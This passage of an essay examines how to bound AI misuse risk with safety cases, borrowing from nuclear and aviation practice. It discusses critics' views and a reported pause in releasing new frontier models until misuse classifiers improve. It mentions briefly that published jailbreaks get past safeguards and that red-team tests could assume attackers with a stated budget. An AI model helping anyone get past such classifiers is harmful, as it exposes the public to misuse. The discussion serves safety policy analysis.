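Any bound on the remaining risk depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose which attackers to consider, which experts to ask, how large a loss to worry about and when the estimate expires. A bound also depends on what the developer does later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices people make. If he is right, a bound is only as reliable as the developer's promise to keep testing and repairing the system.

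Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to "precisely zero", but thinks the right choices can make them "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. To be a bound, "very small" would also need a number and a level of confidence.

### What carries over from nuclear power and aviation

Aviation safety assessments also require judgement. By the rule of three, confirming aviation's limit of one critical failure in a billion flight hours by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a critical failure. Manufacturers can't fly that many hours before an aircraft enters service, so they also rely on tests of individual parts and arguments about how those parts fail. Feakins and colleagues give the example of bird-strike tests on propellers, which are one step in a much longer argument.

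The structure of safety case arguments carries over well to AI. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other industries have since adopted it. Typically, engineers list the hazards, set an acceptable level of risk, explain how they will control each hazard, and keep the argument up to date. A regulator sets the goal and leaves the operator to show how the system meets it.

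Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. They object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should be written for a particular system and updated as that system changes. They also object to separate cases for stages such as pretraining (the first and longest stage of a model's training), because decisions at one stage affect the risks at the next. Westover thinks flexibility is dangerous because auditors without a fixed standard might favour some companies over others. A regulator could set firm rules for what the evidence must include and let each developer make its own argument. That would only partly address Westover's concerns, because Westover also doubts the quality of the arguments.

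Safety cases have also gone wrong in the older industries, where specialists use the term "paper safety" for a case that only confirms a decision people have already made. Westover predicts much the same failure for AI. Feakins and colleagues propose managing risks throughout development rather than abandoning safety cases.

Engineering failure rates carry over less well to AI misuse because people, unlike mechanical parts, can study how a system is tested and exploit what the tests miss. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and cite research that found practical difficulties in applying one field's methods to the other. Aviation engineers can also check their estimates against millions of flights, while there is almost no record of catastrophic AI misuse.

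Security at nuclear plants is a closer comparison than reactor safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes the kind of attackers that a power plant's guards must defeat, and tests the guards with mock attacks. It can do this without estimating how often terrorists will attack. A standard for AI could similarly require a model to withstand a team with a stated budget, skill and amount of time. The comparison no longer holds after a successful attack, because a published jailbreak works for anyone with an account, while a break-in at one plant doesn't give access to the others.

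### The November 2026 release pause

Developers have to decide what to release before these questions are settled. In his November 30 essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. Amodei wrote that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by CyberScoop. The pause delayed some launches and is set to last until the classifiers improve. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

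The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted this delay and that it was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. Some news reports treated the training delay and the release pause as one measure. The training delay lasts until January, or longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress, while the release pause has no set end date and depends on the classifiers.

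A developer can justify such a pause without knowing the total risk. If a new model would give attackers twice as much help, and the number of attackers and the damage per attack stay the same, the share who get past its safeguards has to fall by half to keep the expected harm from rising. A company whose models have improved faster than its classifiers therefore has a reason to wait.

The same reasoning can't show that the earlier level of risk was acceptable. The pause also applies only to new models, so it doesn't address jailbreaks of those already on sale. The passage that CyberScoop quotes doesn't give a figure for the standard, such as a block rate or the minimum time or money an attack should take. Anthropic set the standard, found that its classifiers fell short, and will presumably decide when they meet it. It deserves some credit for acting on an unfavourable result, but outsiders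 can't tell how far short the classifiers fell.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Outsiders can interpret this more easily than an unpublished standard, because it shows that the company is committing staff to the problem, although it doesn't show whether the classifiers will improve.

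Amodei described the delays as costly, but investors didn't seem worried. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The company had gone public on November 19, raising $81 billion. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not concerned enough about AI's risks to delay the share sale. The rise doesn't prove that the pause cost nothing, because lost sales would only appear later, but it weakens the idea that caution always lowers a company's share price.

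Critics of Anthropic mostly responded to the essay as a whole. Mowshowitz agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from economic and social effects. But he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for the much more powerful systems it is trying to build. Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction, but estimated that the training delay, not counting the release pause, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. His main disagreement is about the risk from superintelligent AI rather than misuse. He thinks making that risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement, while better misuse classifiers might take only weeks or months.

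Westover's criticism of making releases depend on safety arguments also applies to the pause, though the article appeared on the same day as Amodei's essay and isn't a reply to it. Holding back a release doesn't stop anyone from stealing the model or the methods behind it. A company that has to stop whenever it finds a problem may also have less reason to run tests that could find one. Westover acknowledges that such a rule could also hold models back for too long, delaying the benefits of AI or letting an adversary get ahead.

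Westover would prefer limits that don't depend on an assessment of each model. One proposal is to bar companies from using an AI model for AI research until six months after they have built it. Anyone can check whether six months have passed, so the rule leaves less room for argument than a judgement about classifiers. But its purpose is to slow AI development, and a similar waiting period for public releases would not show that the safeguards had improved. Outsiders could judge when Anthropic's pause should end only if the company published its standard for the classifiers and let independent testers measure the new ones against it.
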